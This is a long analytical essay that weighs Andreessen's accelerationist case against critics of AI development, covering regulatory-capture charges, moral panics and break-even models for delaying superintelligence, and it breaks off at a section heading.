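The figure comes from a 2004 working paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. Schumpeterian profits, named after Joseph Schumpeter, another patron saint, are what a firm earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its investment. Suppose a firm finds a way to make a $100 product for $90. It can keep the $10 as extra profit or pass it on in lower prices, and the share it keeps shrinks as rivals copy the method. Nordhaus inferred these shares from how prices and profits moved as productivity rose in American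 business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and that this share then falls by about a fifth each year. The firm in the example would keep 70 cents of the $10 at first and less than ten cents a decade later. Over the whole life of an innovation, he estimated that innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the gain.

So Andreessen reports the number correctly. According to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the NBER summary linked in Andreessen's June essay, Nordhaus granted that the number might look implausibly low for such an inventive economy. But it was consistent with another puzzling fact, that American non-financial corporations had earned an average of only 5.9 per cent a year after tax over about forty years, close to their cost of capital. The estimate is good evidence against the view that the owners of a technology normally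 keep most of its benefits. It also gives a reason to support research with public money, since inventors who keep so little of the value they create will probably invent too little.

Nordhaus's 50:1 ratio doesn't show who bears a technology's harms, because he was estimating how the gains are divided. Productivity statistics count firms' inputs and outputs, and mostly leave out losses to people who are neither buyers nor sellers, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. Suppose a product gives its users $100 of benefit, earns its maker $2 and costs strangers $150. If the maker pays nothing for the damage, it will sell the product, and the 50:1 ratio will hold even though society loses $50.

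Nordhaus knows this. He won his Nobel for work on the economics of climate change, and has argued for decades that governments should tax carbon emissions because emitters don't pay for the damage. His 2 per cent is also an average over half a century of innovations of every kind, from better warehouses to the transistor, so no one can infer from it whether a particular AI system will do more good than harm. And "philanthropic" isn't quite the right word for gains that competitors force a firm to give up.

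### Were past warnings always wrong?

In the June 2023 essay Andreessen also appeals to history. He writes that every important new technology, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic, a contagious conviction that it would destroy the world or society. He refers readers to the Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper warnings of this kind and whose Twitter account is another of the patron saints. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chairs his science and technology council. In September 2026 he also said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

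This has some force as a base rate. If most past alarms about technology came to nothing, someone who hears a new alarm and knows nothing else about it should start out sceptical. Andreessen sensibly adds that many technologies did lead to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about.

But the archive can't show how often past warnings came true. If thirty out of a hundred warnings clear enough to check had come true, a collection of the embarrassing ones would contain only the seventy false ones, and anyone who relied on it would conclude that warnings never come true. Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, where those people are in the archive.

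Some people who warned about new technologies were right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that leaded petrol would poison the public so gradually that it would be in nearly universal use before anyone recognised the danger. Manufacturers went ahead anyway, and the last country to sell it for cars, Algeria, stopped only in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer. They were right too, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst never happened. People who know only the outcome could easily mistake that warning for a false alarm.

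Even Andreessen's own examples are mixed. Critics who feared that cars would kill many people were right, since road crashes now kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Societies kept the car and added driving tests, traffic lights, seat belts and crash standards, and in the United States deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90 per cent in a century. The early critics were wrong if they wanted no cars at all, but their fears helped produce the rules that made cars tolerable.

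Some of the old warnings have also not been settled. Andreessen notes that the present panic about AI isn't the first, and links to a piece that calls the mathematician Norbert Wiener "the original AI doomer". Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Ensuring this is now the central problem of alignment research, so it seems premature to count his warning as a mistake.

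Calling a fear a moral panic also assumes that it is out of proportion, since Andreessen defines such a panic as irrational by nature. Showing that the fear is out of proportion requires looking at how the technology works and what could go wrong, and the reception of the electric light is little help with either.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen then turns to the critics' motives. He takes his categories from the economist Bruce Yandle, who introduced them in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer-protection and competition agency. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove their legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, because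 such laws are easy to administer.

Andreessen moves the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to the national Prohibition of the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI could be catastrophic ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He says the bootleggers often get what they want, and the Baptists serve as their cover even when the Baptists are right.

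As evidence, he cites the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis, after which the biggest American banks grew even larger. But several of them had already grown by absorbing failing rivals in 2008, two years before the reform became law. The argument that the banks captured the law depends on showing that its provisions protected them. Some evidence suggests they did, because compliance costs weighed more heavily on small banks, and in 2018 Congress loosened the rules for many of those banks.

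Yandle himself looks at a rule's provisions, explaining in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers care about the details, while Baptists may care most about the broader principle. A bootlegger would never support a ban on drinking on Sundays, because it would cut his own sales. Yandle's favourite case is a 1977 American clean-air law that required scrubbers, an expensive type of filtering equipment, at every new coal-fired power plant, even those burning low-sulphur coal. This suited mining interests in the eastern states, whose dirty coal would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner coal from the west. Yandle lists signs of such deals, including rules that prescribe a particular technology, exemptions for existing producers, and stricter standards for newcomers.

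The theory is therefore useful for examining a proposed AI law, but it is little help in judging whether AI is dangerous. In Yandle's example, the Baptists might be right about alcohol. Supporters of regulation can use the theory too. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another regulatory economist, applies it to deregulation and finds the pattern universal. Accelerationists include both people who sincerely believe that progress is a moral duty and investors who stand to profit from light regulation.

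Andreessen says that people's arguments should be considered on their merits and that impugning their motives isn't enough. He argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code and is not alive. But a guided missile isn't alive either, and it still pursues its target. Whether an AI system could pursue a harmful aim depends on what it does, and being made of code doesn't rule that out. Andreessen also reasonably asks the people who fear extinction what would falsify their hypothesis. He then says their position is so extreme that he will question their motives anyway. He suggests that some want credit for the importance of their work, others are "paid to be doomers", and others belong to a cult.

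The evidence that critics are paid to attack AI is thin. Andreessen writes of people whose universities pay them to do so, and links to a Stanford report. Jacobs followed the link and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had studied AI's benefits and dangers, and had reported many benefits and some causes for concern.

### Enemies, doomers and decels

In the October manifesto, Andreessen begins more generously, writing that "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He then describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" under names that include "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "existential risk". He says many of the ideas behind it derive from communism. By the end of the section, he is describing the people who hold these ideas as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage, and as needing help to escape their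 "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

Andreessen doesn't identify anyone who ran this campaign, and the history of the terms doesn't suggest there was one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought "existential risk" into use in a 2002 paper. He had earlier co-founded an association to promote using technology to enhance human beings, which suggests he was optimistic about technology. "ESG", also on the list, stands for environmental, social and governance standards in investing, and it came into common use through a report that some twenty financial institutions endorsed in 2004. "Risk management", another term on the list, is an ordinary function of any bank or airline.

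Putting all these under one heading makes it hard to object to one and accept another. Some deserve criticism. One can reasonably argue that ESG ratings measure little of value and that fear of nuclear power has done serious harm, but neither point bears on whether an AI company should test a model before releasing it.

Accelerationists also discredit critics by calling them "doomers" and "decels". "Doomer" is used both for people who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone and want to ban it, and for people who put the risk at 5 per cent and want independent audits, so the second group has to answer for the first group's views. "Decel", which echoes "incel", is more descriptive, since many of these people do want AI to slow down, but it presents a position on one technology at one time as a general hostility to progress. Neither word fits Amodei very well, since his company has built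 some of the most capable AI systems in the world.

Labels can mislead in both directions. Opponents sometimes apply "accelerationist" to anybody who doubts that a particular regulation will work.

### When a motive counts as evidence

A speaker's motives sometimes matter. Walton's fourth question is about trustworthiness, and in *On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) he tries to work out what role trust should play in judging expert opinion. It helps to ask how far a claim rests on the speaker's word. If the head of a laboratory says that unpublished tests went well or badly, outsiders can't check, so it makes sense to ask what that person gains by saying so. If the same person argues that audits cost small firms proportionally more than big ones, anyone can examine the reasoning, and the speaker's finances don't affect whether it is sound.

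Even when a motive matters, it rarely shows that a claim is false. Suppose a chief executive who wants protective laws would warn of danger nine times out of ten, whether or not the danger was real. A listener who put the danger at 10 per cent before the warning should still put it at 10 per cent afterwards. The motive makes the warning worthless as evidence but doesn't make the danger less likely. If the executive would instead warn eight times in ten when the danger was real and only twice in ten when it was not, the warning should raise the listener's estimate from 10 per cent to about 31. Statements against the speaker's own interests tend to be of this second kind, because people seldom make them without a reason.

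### The capture charge against Anthropic

In his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

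Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei said in a statement that he believed the company and the administration both wanted AI that benefits Americans and keeps America in the lead, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Anthropic CEO refutes inaccurate claims from Trump's AI czar*. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed to the California AI safety law that Anthropic had supported, whose strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

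That threshold is the kind of detail Yandle would look for, and it makes Sacks's charge look weak for this law. A company that wanted to burden newcomers would be unlikely to back a law that spares them. The threshold doesn't clear Anthropic completely, because a start-up that succeeds will cross it one day, and a company can profit from a reputation for caution without any law.

Sacks made the charge again in September 2026, after the heads of the leading laboratories had called for a slower pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about AI, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly (Center for AI Safety, "AISN #81", September 2026), so it would be odd for Anthropic to have arranged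 his resignation.

Sacks's other reply that month was better. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he told the laboratories they could slow down if they wanted to, without asking the government for anything, and that product liability should discipline them instead of a system of official approval. Liability has an advantage for small companies, which pay nothing in advance and pay later only if their products do harm. It works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

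The demand that the laboratories slow down first is an imperfect test of their sincerity. A sincere company that slows down alone may fall behind a less careful rival, so it has reason to want a law that covers everyone. A cynical company that hopes to raise its rivals' costs wants such a law too, so an observer can learn little about a company's sincerity from its request for one.

The limits a company accepts without a law are better evidence of whether its worry is genuine. According to Amodei in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic has recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company already applies a 14-day version of one of the limits he proposes. In September, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described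 the four biggest laboratories as putting safety ahead of growth "even at a cost". Delays set a company back in a race, so this is some evidence that the worry is genuine. Still, six weeks would be a small loss compared with the benefit of a law that kept competitors out for years.

Amodei published his plan for such a law in November 2026. Sacks again called it "regulatory capture", but this time gave an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He wrote that the measures, which include independent audits, are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, and half at one with $10 million.

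Whether this objection defeats the plan depends on whom the law would cover. If it applied only to the most advanced systems, the small custom models would be exempt. One of its main provisions, a wait before a new model may be used to help build the next, would mostly affect the leading companies, since few start-ups have models good enough for that. But VandeHei and Allen also report AI safety advocates' longstanding answer that small models carry risks too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. That is a reason to cover more models, which would strengthen Sacks's objection. Supporters of the plan can't dismiss the fixed costs he raises as a problem only for the largest companies if they also cite the danger of small models to extend the rules.

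People who support regulation can also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, then immediately warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The investors' own interest

The same questions apply to the people who make the charge. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he went to the White House, and *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) still described him as one that October. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI. Two months after the manifesto appeared, the firm led a large funding round for Mistral, a French company that makes open models and would have faced some of the rules Andreessen opposes. Andreessen treats a think tank salary as enough to make someone a probable bootlegger, and by that standard he would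 be one too.

That standard is too crude for both Andreessen and the think tanks. People often invest in things because they believe in them, and Andreessen was enthusiastic about software long before he owned shares in AI companies. His financial interest is a reason to discount statements that rest on his word, such as his assurance that the AI-risk cult is "obvious to everyone" in the San Francisco area, but not to reject his argument about fixed costs or his reading of Nordhaus.

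A person's past predictions are usually more informative than their motives. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, noted in 2023 that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before the market collapsed. That is relevant to how far to trust his enthusiasm for the next technology, although he was also early and right about the web.

### Letters and laureates on the other side

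People who want AI to slow down rely on famous names at least as heavily as accelerationists do. The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause raised problems under Walton's third question. Its list of signatories at first included people who hadn't signed. The letter also made much the same mistake as making Hayek a patron saint of engineering. Its first footnote cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, but Timnit Gebru and her co-authors protested that their paper had warned against treating such systems as powerful minds, which they said the letter did.

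The statement on extinction two months later had signatories with better credentials. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton and another signatory, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, won Nobel prizes in 2024. All three are experts on how these systems learn, unlike most of the patron saints.

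Their prizes, however, are for building AI, not for predicting its effects on the world. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that computers would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Knowing how a neural network works helps in judging whether people can control one, but it helps much less in predicting how governments and markets will respond.

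There is good reason to trust Hinton's motives, since he gave up a well-paid post at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Andreessen suggests that such people confess guilt to claim credit. That could be true of someone, but the same could be said of any sacrifice, so no behaviour could disprove the suggestion. The motives of other signatories are harder to judge, because some ran companies that new rules would affect, and some researchers on AI risk depend on donors who share their concern.

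Other experts are divided. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was working for Meta at the time, called the idea that AI threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with either Andreessen's picture of a cult that has drawn in a few industry experts or the claim that the field expects disaster.

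The extinction statement gives no evidence, so it fails Walton's sixth question as plainly as the list of saints does. It may justify taking the subject seriously, but the signatories still need to answer Andreessen's question about what would prove them wrong. Some have begun to do so by naming in advance the abilities that would show a model to be dangerous, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and then testing for them.

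## Does slowing AI down cost lives?

Andreessen writes in his manifesto that AI can save lives "if we let it", and he expects it to fix causes of death ranging from car crashes to pandemics. Slowing it will therefore cost lives, Andreessen continues, and deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder". He doesn't spell the argument out, but it seems to need these premises:

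1. AI will prevent a large number of deaths.
2. Slowing AI down postpones this, so people die who would otherwise have lived.
3. Stopping others from preventing a death is morally much like killing.

These premises leave out any deaths AI might cause. If a slower pace makes a catastrophe less likely, it could prevent more deaths than it causes, even if all three premises are true. Fortune (2023) made this objection the day after the manifesto appeared, asking about the lives that AI "could just as theoretically end".

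### What AI has done for medicine

AI probably saves some lives already. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers than ordinary screening and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. This is a good sign, though it doesn't prove that fewer women will die. Researchers at Waymo estimated in 2025 that in 57 million miles of driving, the company's driverless taxis had about 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo has an interest in that result, but the gap is large and supports Andreessen's example of car crashes.

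New drugs are taking longer. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the FDA, the American drug regulator, as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the FDA was due to decide on in early 2027. Psoriasis is rarely fatal, and people dispute whether AI discovered the drug, because the company that found it used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

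Most of that time goes on testing in people. According to FDA figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI, Phase 1 takes several months, Phase 2 up to two years and Phase 3 one to four years. About 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass the third, so only 6 or 7 in every hundred pass all three. AI may improve those odds by proposing better molecules, but it is too early to tell. When *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) examined the question in July, the most closely watched candidates had not yet settled it.

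Delaying AI can still do harm even if drug trials are slow. If medicine is held back mainly by a shortage of good drug candidates, a year's delay in AI makes every later cure a year late, however long the trials take. The same delay would do much less harm if the shortage is of patients, doctors and money for trials, because extra candidates would mostly have to wait to be tested. The Covid vaccines suggest that trials can limit progress more than drug design does. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December.

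### Which AI would a slowdown slow?

The 2023 pause letter and the pacing proposals of 2026 concern the most advanced general-purpose systems. Programs that read mammograms and the software in driverless taxis are not among them. Fortune therefore doubted that anyone was seriously asking to slow AI down in science and medicine.

That was a fair answer in 2023, but it is weaker now that scientists use general-purpose models in their research. Some proposals are also much broader than the letter's. The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would probably hold back medical AI too.

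The largest promises, such as an end to ageing, depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might also cause human extinction. Accelerationists and advocates of a ban on superintelligence therefore both have to weigh its possible benefits against that risk, and neither side can substitute the smaller benefits or risks of an AI that reads mammograms.

### Killing and letting die

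In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other enters the bathroom planning to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while the man watches. Many people judge the two men equally bad, which suggests that letting someone die can be as wrong as killing.

But the man who watches wants the boy dead, knows exactly who will die, and could save him without anyone giving anything up. A legislator who votes to slow AI down doesn't want anybody to die of cancer, doesn't know whom AI would have saved, and may believe that faster development would kill more people. And if every failure to prevent a death were murder, an investor who bought cryptocurrency instead of malaria nets would be a murderer.

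Andreessen could make a better version of this argument, because he is writing about people who stop others from helping. Holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is much closer to killing than standing by on the beach. If AI is the lifeguard, pausing its development is like holding the lifeguard back. But whether the comparison works depends on what the lifeguard is about to do. If he is about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of bathers, holding him back may be right, even if the swimmer drowns.

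Drug regulators regularly face this problem. They can do harm by approving a drug too soon or too late, and they have to decide before knowing which mistake they risk making. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the FDA refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety, while in other countries the drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Critics of the FDA argue that its caution over beta blockers in the 1970s led to the deaths of thousands of heart patients.

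The view that killing is worse than letting die favours caution. If a company releases a dangerous system and people die as a result, they die from something the company did, whereas people who die of cancer during a pause die from the disease. Anyone who holds this view should therefore give extra weight to deaths caused by the system. The following calculation weighs all the deaths equally, as someone who rejects the distinction should.

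### The break-even calculation

Suppose that AI, once in use, would avert a share f of the D deaths that happen each year. A delay of T years then costs f × D × T lives. If the delay also lowers the probability of human extinction by Δp, it saves, on average, Δp × N of the N people now alive. The two are equal when

Δp = f × D × T / N

About 62 million people die each year, and the world's population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many expected lives as it loses. If AI would prevent one death in ten, the figure is 0.075 points, or about one chance in 1,300. The table gives the reduction in extinction risk a delay would need, in percentage points.

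| Deaths AI would avert | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Five-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.37 | 0.75 | 3.7 |
| One in ten | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| As many as die on the roads (about one in fifty) | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

The median risk estimate in Grace and colleagues' survey is 5 per cent. If all of that is extinction risk and AI would end all death, a year's delay would have to cut the risk to 4.25 per cent to save as many lives as it lost. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a cut to about 4.9 per cent would be enough. Both reductions are modest, but 0.75 per cent of the living is 62 million people, so Andreessen is right that delay could mean an enormous loss of life.

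The formula gives every death equal weight, regardless of how many years of life are lost. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took an average of forty from everybody, the threshold for a one-year delay would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.19. But if AI could make everybody young again, an 80-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as many years as a child would, and the threshold would return to 0.75 points.

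The formula also gives no weight to anyone not yet born, and it takes the fall in risk as given.

### Would a delay make AI safer?

Delay doesn't automatically lower the risk from AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument that alignment research may depend on progress in the most advanced AI systems. If so, slowing that progress also slows the research, and the world may face much the same danger a little later.

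*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar problem for a laboratory that can pause development. A pause prevents the new danger that comes from building stronger systems, but the danger from existing systems continues. Suppose that danger is 0.1 per cent a month. If researchers learn nothing during a six-month pause, it adds 0.6 percentage points of risk with no benefit. If their work reduces the danger by about a tenth each month, the pause adds only 0.45 points, and it is worthwhile if what they learn reduces later risks by more than that.

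Safety researchers would probably still have work to do during a pause at the frontier, since they are far from understanding existing models. But people who want a pause need to say how much it would reduce the risk, and they often say only how large the risk is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a worldwide halt. By the formula, if superintelligence would end all death, a five-year halt would have to reduce that risk from 10 per cent to about 6.3 per cent to break even for people now alive. The proposal concedes that five years might reduce the risk substantially or might not be enough, and asks leaders to weigh the benefits and risks of pauses of different lengths.

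### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

Nick Bostrom has written influential arguments for both caution and speed. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated that every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He nevertheless concluded that anyone who wants the future to contain as many good lives as possible should put preventing extinction ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction loses all of it. On this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If only people now alive count, the break-even formula gives a delay of about sixteen months for the same cut in risk, even if AI would prevent every death.

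Later in the same paper, Bostrom considered people who care mainly about those who exist now or will exist, and who think it bad to lose a life but not bad that a possible person never lives. He concluded that they should put more emphasis on speed, because people alive today can enjoy a wonderful future only if it arrives before they die. They would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

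Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this case out in detail, considering only people alive today. Others had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. He compares it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day as it is. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which works out at about 1,400 more years. Choosing between launching now and never, a person gains expected years of life as long as the chance x that everybody dies satisfies

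(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The more useful question is how long to wait, and here Bostrom assumes that the risk shrinks by a steady percentage each year as safety research advances. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

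where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate now and m₁ the much lower one afterwards. If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the formula recommends launching at once. With a risk of 20 per cent that shrinks by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months. With a risk of 50 per cent it is 9.4 years. Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch, because waiting either gains too little or soon does its job.

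### Which assumptions change the answer

The figures below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the row above and adds one.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Future years count for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
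| Life afterwards is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| Extra years matter less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The best launch date varies little if safety research moves quickly, but if it moves slowly, the date ranges from immediately to a generation away, depending on values that reasonable people could set differently. Launching on the best date can still carry a lot of risk. In the middle column of the last row, the best policy is to launch with a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

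The effect of discounting, or counting future years for less, depends on whether the gains or the losses come later. In Bostrom's basic model it favours waiting, because the extra centuries of life lose much of their value. It favours speed in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which considers a planner who weighs faster growth now against extinction later. Without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, so no gain can make up for losing it. Discounting allows quick gains to outweigh even certain extinction, if the extinction comes late enough.

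A less visible assumption, about the death rate, probably matters more. Bostrom's rate of one in 40 a year gives the right average for remaining life, but it implies that more than 200 million people will die next year, over three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so a short delay would lose fewer lives than the model implies. In the basic model, with risk falling by a tenth each year, an immediate launch is best whenever the risk is below about 19 per cent at his rate, but only below about 6 per cent at the actual death rate. At a risk of 20 per cent, using the actual rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for the ageing of today's population. Delay would still lose lives, but the correction makes launching a good deal less urgent.

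The analysis also gives accelerationists an argument that the simple formula doesn't, because Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to hurry towards that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports speed now only if somebody can be trusted to pause later, when the commercial and military temptation to go ahead is greatest.

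Success in medicine would make superintelligence less urgent. Bostrom doubts that near-superintelligent AI would reduce deaths quickly, because of clinical trials, but he notes that if weaker AI or ordinary research produced effective anti-ageing treatments, people could wait much longer for superintelligence. If AI soon cures many diseases, as Andreessen hopes, that would therefore weaken his case against slowing its most powerful forms.

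### How critics answer Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's analysis ignores what people want. Many care about future generations, and Häggström thinks the average person would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse. That is a guess, but it raises a real problem for the surgery comparison. A heart patient is already seriously ill and can refuse the operation, whereas most people are in reasonable health and nobody has asked for their consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. An accelerationist could answer that nobody asks dying people for permission to delay it, either.

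In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argues that the same reasoning would have required earlier generations to stake humanity's survival on very slim hopes of immortality. This isn't quite fair, because a slim enough hope would fail Bostrom's test. But the simplest version of the test requires only a 3 per cent chance of success. By that standard, a medieval kingdom should have tried to find the elixir of life even if it had a 4 per cent chance of succeeding and a 96 per cent chance of ending the human race.

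Bostrom replies there that he doesn't hold the view that only existing people matter, but studies it as one part of a more plausible, mixed position. He adds that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. Another participant cites falling birth rates and survey research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people didn't find human extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly. This evidence shows that few people think as Bostrom did in 2003, but not that they are indifferent to whether anyone comes after them. Even a little concern for the future matters a great deal when the whole future is at stake.

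People who care about the future can still accept some risk, however. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other threats to humanity that accumulate during the wait. In that model, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the launch risk, proportionally, faster than the other threats build up. Binder was surprised by how easily it became rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

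Bostrom says that his analysis implies no particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into military programmes or less careful countries. Critics expect readers to drop the qualifications, and some readers already have. In *Import AI 445* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic headed his summary of the paper with the claim that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it".

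### What "murder" adds

Whether a delay leads to more deaths overall depends on how many deaths AI would avert, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood. Nobody knows any of these well, and calling the delay murder provides no evidence about them. The word treats people who might die because of a delay as certain victims and leaves out the people a delay might save. It also accuses those who want to wait of a crime that normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, which people don't have if they support a pause because they believe it will save lives.

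The same accusation can be made just as easily against AI companies. A company that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction causes 83 million deaths on average, more than the number of deaths worldwide in a year. By Andreessen's standard, that would be murder on a far larger scale. But the company's engineers may sincerely believe that their system is safe, or that it will save more people than it endangers. If they are wrong, they have made a terrible mistake rather than committed mass murder.

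Some people on the cautious side make accusations of this kind. A critic in the discussion of Bostrom's paper compares its ethical standpoint to that of someone willing to kill others to stay alive, and calls such a goal "deeply sociopathic". Another participant objects that people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold views like the one Bostrom examines. Häggström finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and sees a "shockingly elitist mindset" in Bostrom's silence about consent. He gives reasons, which would be just as good without the insults. He also says Dario Amodei is pressing ahead in the AI race more for glory and ambition than for money. Later that year, Amodei publicly called for a slowdown.

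## Why is the case made in religious language?

Andreessen writes near the start of his manifesto that he is "here to bring the good news", the literal meaning of "gospel". Dozens of his sentences begin "We believe", as the Nicene Creed does, and he ends by naming his patron saints. The founders of e/acc write about faith, and the investor Peter Thiel lectures on the Antichrist. Some of these people are joking, some are using a metaphor, and at least one seems to mean it, so their religious language has no single explanation.

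### Good news, alchemy and faith

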